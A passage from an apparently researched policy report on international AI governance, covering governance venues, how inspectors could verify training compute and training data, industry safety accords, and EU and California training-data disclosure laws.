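Specialists have made more progress on testing. In November 2024, government institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its mission statement (2024), the network promised joint research, common ways of testing advanced models, shared approaches to interpreting the results, and help for countries with less expertise. The members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

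In a first joint exercise, institutes in the network tested Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had already published the model's weights, so they needed no company's permission. Testing an unreleased model depends on the developer's cooperation or on a national law. The network cannot compel anyone, and China is not among its founders. But its members can find out why two laboratories get different results for the same model, which an inspectorate would need to know before it could accuse anyone of breaking a rule.

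The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has a legally binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, but its obligations apply only to those that ratify it. They must make sure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights and must deal with the risks from private companies, though they have some choice about how. They must also report to a conference of the parties on what they have done.

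The convention protects personal data, so it could help patients whose records are used to train AI. It does much less to govern compute, because it exempts activities that protect national security and most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. Large training runs usually count as such research and development.

The G20 is the only established economic forum of its size that includes the United States, China and most of the other large economies. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The United Kingdom holds the presidency in 2027, after the United States, and can use it to put AI on the agenda. The G20 has no inspectors or permanent secretariat, and its declarations need consensus. A British proposal for a shared definition of an AI incident might pass, but a proposal for international inspections would need President Trump's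 agreement.

| Venue | Members | What it can do | Data or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | Two | Pass on warnings of serious incidents | Neither, in the published terms |
| Network of safety institutes | Ten founders, including the United States | Run joint tests and compare methods | Mostly finished models |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify, in Europe and beyond | Bind members and review their reports | Personal data |
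| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Issue declarations by consensus | Whatever members agree to discuss |
| WAICO | 29 founders, including China and Russia | Promote cooperation | Mainly access to technology |

Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, is not a member of the UN. It does belong to the WTO and to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, which held the Shenzhen summit. Counting chips as they leave the factory might therefore be easier through one of those bodies than through the UN.

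### What a body without the United States and China would cover

A body that included every country except the United States and China would cover 10% of the computing power in the largest known clusters, according to the Scientific Panel's figures. The 21 countries that signed the September statement would cover less, because several large economies did not sign it. China's share is 15%, so WAICO's members would cover between 15% and 25%, most of it Chinese.

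These shares are uncertain because they leave out clusters that outsiders haven't identified. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public list of large AI clusters, estimated in 2025 that its list captured only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. But the broad picture is fairly robust. If China had twice as much computing power as the known clusters suggest, the American share would fall from 75% to 65%, China's would rise to 26%, and the rest of the world would have about 9%.

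A small share can still include a very large training run. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the September statement, is building a data-centre campus with OpenAI and other American companies, which planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is enough power for roughly 140,000 of NVIDIA's H100s, which could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. An inspectorate of willing states would therefore have large runs to inspect, unless the American owners moved them to data centres in Texas.

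The signatories have more influence over how chips are made. The Dutch government, which also published the September statement, controls exports of ASML's chip-printing machines, and German firms supply the mirrors and lasers for those machines. South Korean companies made about four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, which leading AI chips need to work.

Threatening to cut off the United States would be reckless, however. ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego, so Washington could block their export in return. South Korea's memory makers would lose their best customers, and chips already in American data centres would keep working. Carrying out the threat would hurt the signatories about as much as the United States, and American officials would probably not believe it.

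South Korea could use its position more gently by publishing how much of this memory its companies sell. Each H100 contains five stacks of it, so a million stacks is enough for at most 200,000 of those chips. A yearly figure, adjusted for newer designs, would give every government a rough check on claims about the world's supply of AI chips. It would exclude Chinese-made memory and not show where the chips ended up, but nobody would need to enter a data centre.

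The signatories have more leverage because they control access to their markets. The European Commission joined the September statement, and it already enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models sold in Europe. Developers must tell the Commission when a model passes 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025, and must publish a summary of the training data. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. These rules cover both the data and the compute used to train American models sold in Europe, and they do not require American consent. They do not apply to a model that a company trains and uses only internally outside Europe.

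An agreement on data gives its signatories leverage mainly over data that developers have not yet collected. For example, Kenya, Singapore and Germany could agree on the same conditions for access to hospital records. A company that refused those conditions would not get the records, but it could still train its model.

### Those left out, and the choice of the mildest rules

Countries outside a small group have good reason to distrust it. A deal between the United States and China could protect both from accidents while leaving the other 191 UN members to learn about the risks from the news. The deal could also keep other countries from catching up. If the two agreed that nobody else should train models above a certain size, they might describe the limit as a safety measure, but India could reasonably object that they were acting as a cartel.

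States that join a club late are also at a disadvantage. China applied to rejoin the world trade system in 1986 and became a WTO member only in 2001, after negotiating over rules that others had written. A group on AI compute could reduce this problem by publishing its entry conditions at the start and applying them to its founders too.

When there are several venues, states can also take a subject to whichever suits them. Cihon and colleagues describe how richer countries resisted attempts to address trade-related intellectual property at UNCTAD, where developing countries had a strong voice, and moved the subject to WIPO and then to the WTO despite those countries' protests. The United States has led most of the successful moves of this kind, but weaker states and campaigners can make them too. Frustrated with slow talks on landmines, some of them went outside the usual forum and secured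 the 1997 treaty banning the weapons.

As with copyright, having different rules in different venues does less harm when member states regulate the AI systems sold in their markets than when they regulate only the training done on their territory. A company that wants to sell in three markets has to meet the strictest of their rules. Rules that depend on where training happens are easier to avoid for data than for compute, because data is easier to move than 100,000 chips.

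Supporters of small groups reply that trade and arms control agreements often began with a few countries. The trade rules that about two dozen countries adopted in 1947 grew into the WTO, which now has 166 members. In July 1963, after years of failure in wider talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom met in Moscow and agreed in less than two weeks to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 other states later joined the ban.

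The test ban shows the drawback of moving that fast. The three governments could detect most of the explosions it banned from a distance, but they could not agree on how many inspections they would need to check for underground tests, so they left those tests out. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty's membership grew quickly, but a treaty banning all nuclear tests did not follow until 1996 and has still not entered into force.

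Negotiations among small groups can also fail. In 1995 the OECD's members, most of them rich, began to write a treaty on foreign investment that other countries could join later. Campaigners attacked it, France withdrew, and the talks collapsed in 1998. The negotiators disagreed among themselves even though the group was small, and developing countries felt little loyalty to a text they had not helped to write.

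## Can an outside body check what a model was trained on?

An agreement on AI training would face the same problem that limited the 1963 test ban, which is how to check compliance. Some facts about a training run can be observed from outside the building, but others are recorded only in the developer's files.

### One training run as compute and as data

Suppose a company trains a language model with 400 billion parameters (another name for weights) on 15 trillion tokens of text. For each token, the software does about six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is

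6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

One chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second would need almost 3,000 years to do this computation, but 16,000 such chips would need about 65 days. Including cooling, the chips would draw about 22 megawatts, roughly as much as 18,000 American homes. The company therefore needs a large building with a strong grid connection.

The text takes up about 4 bytes per token, or 60 terabytes in all, which would fit on three large hard disks. An engineer could send all of it abroad in about 13 hours over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

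The formula includes the number of tokens but not their content. If the company replaced 10 billion tokens of recipes with 10 billion tokens of virology, the run would still take 65 days and use the same amount of electricity.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, recommends starting with compute because outsiders can detect and measure it and suppliers can withhold it. The brief also lists the origin of training data among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future, but most of the experiments do not justify that much optimism.

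### Checking compute

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, divides the checking of compute into three tasks for inspectors: tracking new chips, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and monitoring activity at known sites. The paper compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they focus mostly on known sites.

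A chip register, which lists each chip's owner and location, would help with new chips. Few companies make the chips and their memory, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, around 60 times as many as the example run needs. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

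Satellite images can help find large data centres, because those that draw more than about 10 megawatts need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. Software that searched satellite images for such sites found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this threshold comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if a government tried hard to hide them.

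The example run, at 22 megawatts, is well above the threshold. The same run on 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, would take almost three years. But if the compute needed for a given ability fell to an eighth in two years, as the past trend suggests, 1,000 chips could then produce an equally capable model in about four months. Finding undeclared sites is therefore the part of compute verification most likely to fail as training becomes more efficient.

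Inspectors can also use electricity records to choose which buildings to visit, but the records do not show that anyone is training AI there. Other researchers estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and some factories and cryptocurrency mines also use large, steady amounts of power.

An electricity meter is more informative when inspectors know which building to check. The example training run would use about 35 million kilowatt-hours over 65 days. If the building used 50 million in that time, the company would have to explain the other 15 million. It might have used that electricity to answer chatbot users' questions, so an inspector would have to distinguish that work from training.

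*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software can do this fairly well in cloud data centres that cooperate. It becomes less accurate when a developer spreads training across several providers, and nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who tries to disguise the work. Researchers are also trying finer measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current that flows into an NVIDIA H200 chip, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes keeping a record of the data that pass in and out of a cluster. Both methods apply to equipment whose location inspectors already know.

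Reporting thresholds determine which companies have to declare anything. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared cap the size of a training run, at limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The example run would exceed the two lowest caps, and it would need a licence under the other two proposals because their licensing rules start at 10^25 FLOP.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a way to check developers' reports of large training runs through the companies that rent out computing power. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large run, and the provider would confirm the notification before supplying the chips. The board considers this technically feasible. The provider knows how many chips it rents out and for how long, so it can estimate the maximum number of operations they could have performed. However, a developer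 that owns its data centre has no provider to check its report, so an inspector would have to visit.

For compute, an outside body could confirm that a declared site exists, count its chips and judge whether a declared run of this size is plausible. All of that depends on the host country letting inspectors in. Without that access, the body could still find most very large sites through satellite images and sales records, but it could not tell what their owners were doing with them. It also could not rule out an undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips in some country.

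### Making a training run leave a record

An inspector who opens a server sees chips, but cannot see what they were doing last month. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips keep a record of their own. (Chinchilla is a language model that Google's DeepMind announced in 2022.)

At random moments, software built into each chip would take a snapshot of the weights in its memory. It would then calculate a hash of the snapshot, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. A change to a single weight produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. The chip would store the hash for an inspector, so the weights would stay with the developer.

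Meanwhile the developer would keep a transcript of the run, containing the training data in the order it was used, the settings, and copies of the weights from various stages, called checkpoints. An inspector would later pick chips at random, read the stored hashes and ask the developer for a transcript that leads to the hashed weights. Since the data and settings almost completely determine the weights, a transcript of some other run should not match.

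The inspector doesn't have to open every chip. If a fraction *f* of a large collection has some feature, then *k* random draws will find at least one example with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

The 16,000 chips in the example run are about 0.08% of the 20.2 million in the world, so about 3,800 random draws would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Shavit's own calculation also allows for chips that happened to take no snapshot in the relevant month. It assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of detecting any run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to check roughly 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the UN's nuclear agency had in 2021.

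The method suits rules for the very largest runs, because policing smaller ones would take many more inspectors. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. By Shavit's figures, catching every run of that size among 10 million H100s would take 2.4 million checks a year, or about 2,400 inspectors at the same rate.

Shavit presented the scheme as an incomplete design. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and inspectors might not be able to add them. The scheme also needs a reliable way to tell a true transcript from a false one.

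### Testing a developer's account of its data

An inspector could check what a model was trained on by repeating the entire training run and comparing the results, but this would take as much computing power as the developer used. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for tests that would need far less.

In their method, the developer hashes every document before training and combines the hashes into a single number. That number determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the documents. If the developer later removes a document from the list, or changes a comma in one, the list produces a different order that doesn't match the checkpoints. This makes it very hard to train a model first and invent a more acceptable data set for it afterwards.

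The inspector then tests whether the model was trained on the declared documents at the declared time. Just after a language model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage slightly better than similar text it has not trained on. This advantage fades as training continues. For each checkpoint, the inspector measures how well the model predicts a small sample of the documents declared as used just before it. If the usual improvement is missing, the model probably did not train on those documents at that point.

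Finally, the inspector repeats a few segments of the run. The inspector trains from one checkpoint on the declared data and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. The weights never match exactly because chips introduce tiny random differences, so the test allows a small margin. Repeating 1% of the example run would take 160 chips 65 days.

Choi and colleagues tested these ideas mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved 18 checkpoints, one after every 1,000 updates. Their new tests used 1% of the data in each segment and added about 1.3% to the computing power needed for training, not counting any repeated segments.

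In one experiment, researchers trained models without 5%, 50% or 95% of the text listed in the transcript. The prediction test distinguished all of these runs from runs with accurate transcripts across 20 repetitions. The test also worked on public models with up to a billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models but weakened near the end of training.

The results were different when the researchers added undeclared data to one segment of the run, either web text or a smaller amount of computer code. The prediction test found nothing, because inspectors can only test a model on documents they have. But the added data made the weights change by an unusual amount in that segment, and repeating the segment confirmed that the transcript was false.

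Choi and colleagues acknowledged that the method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and so could not yet detect copyright violations. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and receiving rewards, because nobody can list those data before the run starts. This gap is serious because frontier models now learn partly in simulations. The developer also has to give the inspector its data, weights and code, or at least load them onto a computer that both sides trust, and companies have strong reasons to resist doing either.

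The experiment was also tiny compared with the example run, which is more than five million times larger in FLOP. The tests might work as well at that size, and the trend with larger models is encouraging, but a result from GPT-2 doesn't establish a working inspection system.

### What researchers have added since

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have gone furthest in making such a record practical for language models. Their software runs beside the training program. At every update, it fingerprints the weights and the batch of text and adds both fingerprints to a signed chain of records. It repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the recorded text produces the recorded change. Someone else can then check the whole chain on a single processor core without repeating the training.

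They tested it on models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. For the largest, training took up to 19% longer and needed up to 11% more memory. If the same overhead applied to the example run, it would take up to 77 days instead of 65. The software detected substituted, added and missing text almost every time when there was enough of it to matter, based on earlier research into how much text it takes to plant unwanted behaviour in a model.

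This improves on the 2023 tests, especially for text that a developer has added. A checker with full access to the training record can ask whether the developer used a particular passage and can get evidence that it did not. But the example model is 200 times larger than the biggest one tested, and these tests used two chips at a time instead of 16,000. The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a protected program on its own machine. Liu and Sharma built that version for researchers who want to prove their results to one another. The assumption may be reasonable for them, but it is a much bigger one to make about a rival government.

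Another line of work uses zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematical proofs that a calculation gave a stated result without revealing the private numbers that went into it. In principle, a company could prove that its weights came from a fixed set of documents without showing an inspector the weights or the documents. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), some systems prove every weight update and can combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole training run.

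Such proofs are still slow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that training is far harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because it is long, partly random and much more complex. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, proving one update of the 400-billion-parameter model would take about 11 hours, and the run would have hundreds of thousands of updates. Better methods and more machines would reduce that time, but much more progress is needed.

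Another kind of proof takes less computation and certifies one property of a finished model, such as its score on questions an auditor chooses. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes this approach and keeps the weights hidden. Such a proof could help show that a company had not exaggerated its model's abilities, but a score does not reveal which documents the model was trained on.

Companies could also keep a simple ledger of hashes, which costs very little. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes one and notes that an auditor can use it to confirm that nobody has altered the records since the company made them, but not that the company trained the model as recorded.

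If a developer cooperates, an outside body could therefore confirm quite a lot about the data the developer declares. It could check that a list of documents has not changed and, at least for small models, that the list matches what the model was trained on. It could then search the documents for virology papers or count the languages. But it could not tell from the training run who wrote a document or whether they had agreed to its use. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) points out that many widely used data sets have missing or ambiguous licence information, so a novelist who learns for certain that a company used her book may still have to argue about the licence.

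A correct list can be incomplete in another way. If 10 billion of the tokens are text that another model wrote, the list will include that text but will not show what the other model was trained on. An inspector would need that model's records as well.

### Looking for data that nobody declared

The sampling formula shows how much the amount of undeclared data matters. If it makes up 0.1% of the total, or 15 billion tokens in the example, 3,000 random samples will find some of it with 95% probability:

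1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 0.95.

Now suppose the company added only 100 million tokens, or about 10,000 scientific papers. These would make up one part in 150,000 of the training data, and the inspector would need about 450,000 samples for the same 95% chance. At one minute per sample, one person would need about four years to read them, but software could sort them much faster.

The source of the samples therefore matters more than their number. The formula assumes that the inspector draws at random from everything the model learned from and recognises undeclared material every time. If the company supplies only its declared documents, *f* is zero, and the inspector could read them all without finding any undeclared material. Repeating parts of the training run avoids this problem because the inspector samples the training itself. If 300 updates contain undeclared text, Liu and Sharma's software,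 which repeats 1% of updates, has a 95% chance of repeating at least one of them.

Small amounts of training data matter for the safety case. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach dangerous biology to models that had never learned it, they used up to 300 million tokens. In the example run, training on 100 million tokens would take less than 40 seconds of the 65 days, which is too short for any inspector to detect from an electricity meter.

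*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It studies ways to check the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. That scope includes a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about 100% of it, because a developer could break the latter with very little compute. In the example, the remaining 10% is 1.5 trillion tokens, 15,000 times as much as those 10,000 papers. A rule that most of the data must come from licensed sources might therefore be enforceable, but a complete ban on a few thousand documents would be much harder to enforce.

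Proving that a developer did not train on particular data has long been the weakest part of this research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed it as unsolved, both for individual samples and for entire data sets. Liu and Sharma have a method for models of up to 2 billion parameters, provided that the protected program works as intended and the record covers the whole training run. Their method cannot check a model whose developer kept no such record.

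Inspectors looking for dangerous knowledge can also test the finished model. If it can give expert help with a pathogen, the body has a reason to act, whichever papers the model learned from. Testing is less useful to patients who want to know whether a company used their medical records, because a model may have learned from a record without ever repeating it.

Employees may know what the tests miss. Baker and colleagues suggest confidential channels for whistleblowers and interviews with staff. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. A second data centre would be difficult to keep secret among so many people, but far fewer need to know about one extra folder of documents. That number may fall further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

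An outside body might be able to find large amounts of undeclared data if it can repeat part of the training run. But it cannot currently certify that a frontier model was trained only on the documents its developer listed.

### How long preparation would take

The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks advanced checks built into chips would take "a few years" to develop and install on enough of the world's computing power. It suggests starting with companies' own reports and with records that are difficult to falsify. Experts disagree widely about whether built-in checks could ever satisfy rival states. The most optimistic estimate in the brief is two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic experts consider it impossible.

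With a range that wide, a government can find an expert to support almost any policy. Asking which checks are close to ready makes more sense. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists and describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others.

| Layer | How it would work | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run | More secure designs, and perhaps new chips |
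| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips | New methods of analysis and, for the strongest version, redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Inspectors compare power use and repeated segments with what the company declared | Suitable sensors, secure housings and computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Legal protection and safe contact with inspectors |
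| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Agreement on who answers and about what |
| National intelligence | Governments gather their own evidence | Little, for states that already have the agencies |

The three layers that rely on people could begin with relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how well they would work. They expect that a determined state could get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Engineers could add sensors and some network taps to existing data centres, but replacing chips would be far more expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

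Some of the uncertainty may reflect how little anyone has spent on research. The study mentions $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on devices that could monitor AI chips, and a further $2 million to $10 million that a funder expected to give for related work. At $30,000 each, the 2024 grants would have bought fewer than 140 H100 chips. A government could learn much more about whether verification is possible for less than the price of one frontier training run.

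An outside body would probably get usable results for compute first. Most of the methods for registering new chips, reporting large training runs and visiting declared sites already exist, so countries could start with those and add sensors as they become reliable. For declared data, the next step is to test something like Liu and Sharma's software on a frontier model with a developer that volunteers, and then have skilled opponents try to fool it. No comparable step would settle the matter for undeclared data, because even a perfect record of one training run does not cover a run that nobody recorded. A ban on using particular documents would therefore depend partly on finding hidden chips and on employees who are willing to talk.

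## Can AI companies be inspected without losing their secrets?

Companies object that they could lose their lead over competitors if they open their data, weights and code to an inspector. This objection is much stronger against publishing the material than against showing it in confidence, and stronger against inspecting data than against inspecting compute.

### What companies fear

Developers treat how they choose and mix training data as a recipe. Two companies can start with the same web pages and produce different models because they filter the pages differently and use different proportions of code, novels and mathematics. In 2023, researchers at Google and Stanford University trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a public collection of text and changed only the proportions of its sources. With the better mix, the model reached the same accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. A competitor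 who learned that recipe could match the accuracy of the original run with about 60% less computing.

Some details are more valuable than others, though. Meta disclosed that the training data for Llama 3 were about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages, but it did not disclose the list of sources.

A list of sources can also lead to lawsuits. In February 2023, Meta's paper on the first Llama model listed Books3, a collection that contained pirated copies of nearly 200,000 books. Authors found out through this disclosure and cited the paper when they sued Meta that July. Meta released Llama 2 the same month and described its training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The company's lawyers had an understandable reason for caution, but wanting to avoid lawsuits is different from protecting a trade secret.

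Inspections could also leak secrets to competitors or foreign governments. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes, which someone could copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second in about 11 minutes. Even if every inspector were honest, an intelligence agency could steal the weights by breaking into the inspectors' computers.

Companies also complain that rules constrain only honest developers. A developer that declares its sources may be sued over them, while one that lies, or trains in a country outside the agreement, avoids both the lawsuit and the paperwork. This is a good argument against rules that nobody checks, but a weak one against inspection, because inspection is supposed to catch developers that lie.

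Compute is less sensitive. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on up to 16,000 H100 chips, and competitors could not build the model from those figures. In 2023, however, OpenAI withheld the amount of compute used for GPT-4, along with details of its data, citing competition and safety.

### A divided industry and a voluntary accord

Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for common tests and incident reports in September 2026, but other company heads want much less. A week earlier, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had written that no slowdown was needed because people won't use AI agents that fail to do what they ask. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, reports that he gave the delayed release of Meta's own agent, Muse, as an example of companies policing themselves. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, saw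 no need for new laws and said that companies should pause if they find that a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

Zuckerberg's argument works for faults that customers notice. A customer whose agent books the wrong flight can switch to another company. But the customer has no easy way to tell whether the company trained the agent on stolen medical records. And a model that helps someone design a virus may be doing what its user asked.

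Amodei has called on developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they supported the idea, but Stokel-Walker notes that they did not help work out the details. Anthropic also committed to independent evaluators, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Tony Oweke, the former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, complained that technology companies call on governments to act together but "have failed to show up in any meaningful ways" at the UN's discussions.

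On 29 September, both camps signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The parties were President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, along with Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX). The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The controls are meant to monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems.

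The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the accord's text, it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Trump doubted that outsiders could do much: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models."

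In early December the companies accepted a schedule. By 31 December each is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

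An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. It is a fair question, though she has a commercial interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited audits of this kind. Companies also have a mixed record of keeping their promises. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* (2025) cites research that found they honoured voluntary AI commitments about 52% of the time.

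The reported commitments do not cover training data or the size of training runs. But under the accord, six companies have agreed to let outsiders examine their safety controls, so they can no longer easily make the industry's argument that any outside inspection would be ruinous. The remaining disputes are over who picks the inspectors, what they may look at and who reads their report.

### Public summaries in Europe and California

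Two laws already require companies to publish information about their training data. One applies in the European Union, where companies that release a new general-purpose model have had to publish a summary of its training content since August 2025, using a European Commission template.

The template covers public data sets, licensed data, scraped web pages, users' data, and text or images made by other models. A company must name the large public data sets it used. For scraped pages, it must list the 10% of web domains from which it took the most content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A company must also explain how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

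The Commission lets companies keep some details secret. They do not have to name the publishers that licensed work to them, and they report the amount of data only in wide ranges. One range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a competitor learns very little from it. If a company scraped 20 million domains, it would name 2 million of them in its summary, and a photographer's small portfolio site would probably be among the other 18 million.

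Companies must also keep a more detailed file on where the data came from, how they selected it, and how much compute the training took. The Commission can demand this file, but officials who read it have a legal duty to protect trade secrets. Because the public sees only an outline, this arrangement answers much of the companies' objection.

The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, evaluate models and impose fines, but companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Under the Act's preamble, officials check whether a company has met its obligations and do not examine the training data work by work for copyright. After four months of enforcement, it is too early to tell whether the summaries are accurate.

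California's AB 2013, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a high-level summary of the data sets they used. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), developers must give the data's sources and collection dates, and state whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether they used synthetic data. An illustrator who suspects that a model learned from her drawings might find a data set and a period to investigate. However, the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works, as Popular AI points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

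Julius Hattingh of the Institute for Law & AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published their summaries. xAI instead filed a lawsuit in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its data sets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also invoked the constitutional protections of free speech, property and due process.

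CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), which supports the law, objects to xAI's property claim because the data xAI wants to keep secret includes personal data and copyrighted works obtained from other people. xAI has a partial answer, because a collection can be a secret even if each item in it is public. Anyone can look up a bakery's address, but a flour company's list of the 500 bakeries that pay on time may be worth protecting.

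In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He wrote that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). PPC Land reports that the court considered the property claim too abstract because xAI needed to show that the information it would have to disclose was a trade secret.

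The defeat was limited, because the judge also found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026). That is less than the likelihood of success required for an emergency order. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that the judge did not rule the law constitutional. xAI appealed and told the Ninth Circuit in May that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later.

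xAI has so far failed to persuade a judge that publishing a high-level summary would destroy its trade secrets. That ruling is weak evidence about the risk of letting an inspector read the data itself. But trade secret law generally protects information that its owner shares in confidence, so an inspector with a duty of secrecy poses a different legal problem from a public web page. xAI's conduct fits this distinction, since it is fighting the requirement to publish the web page but has agreed to hire an auditor.

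### Inspectors in chemical plants

Chemical companies once had similar fears about losing secrets to inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. It also lets international inspectors into private factories, because many ingredients of nerve agents are also used to make pesticides, plastics or ink. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a body in The Hague with 193 member states.

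The inspectors have made more than 4,000 industry inspections. In a normal year before the Covid pandemic, they made 241, or roughly one for every 20 of the nearly 5,000 plants they could have visited. They go more often to plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals. For most other plants, the host country gets five days' notice and the inspection lasts up to 24 hours.

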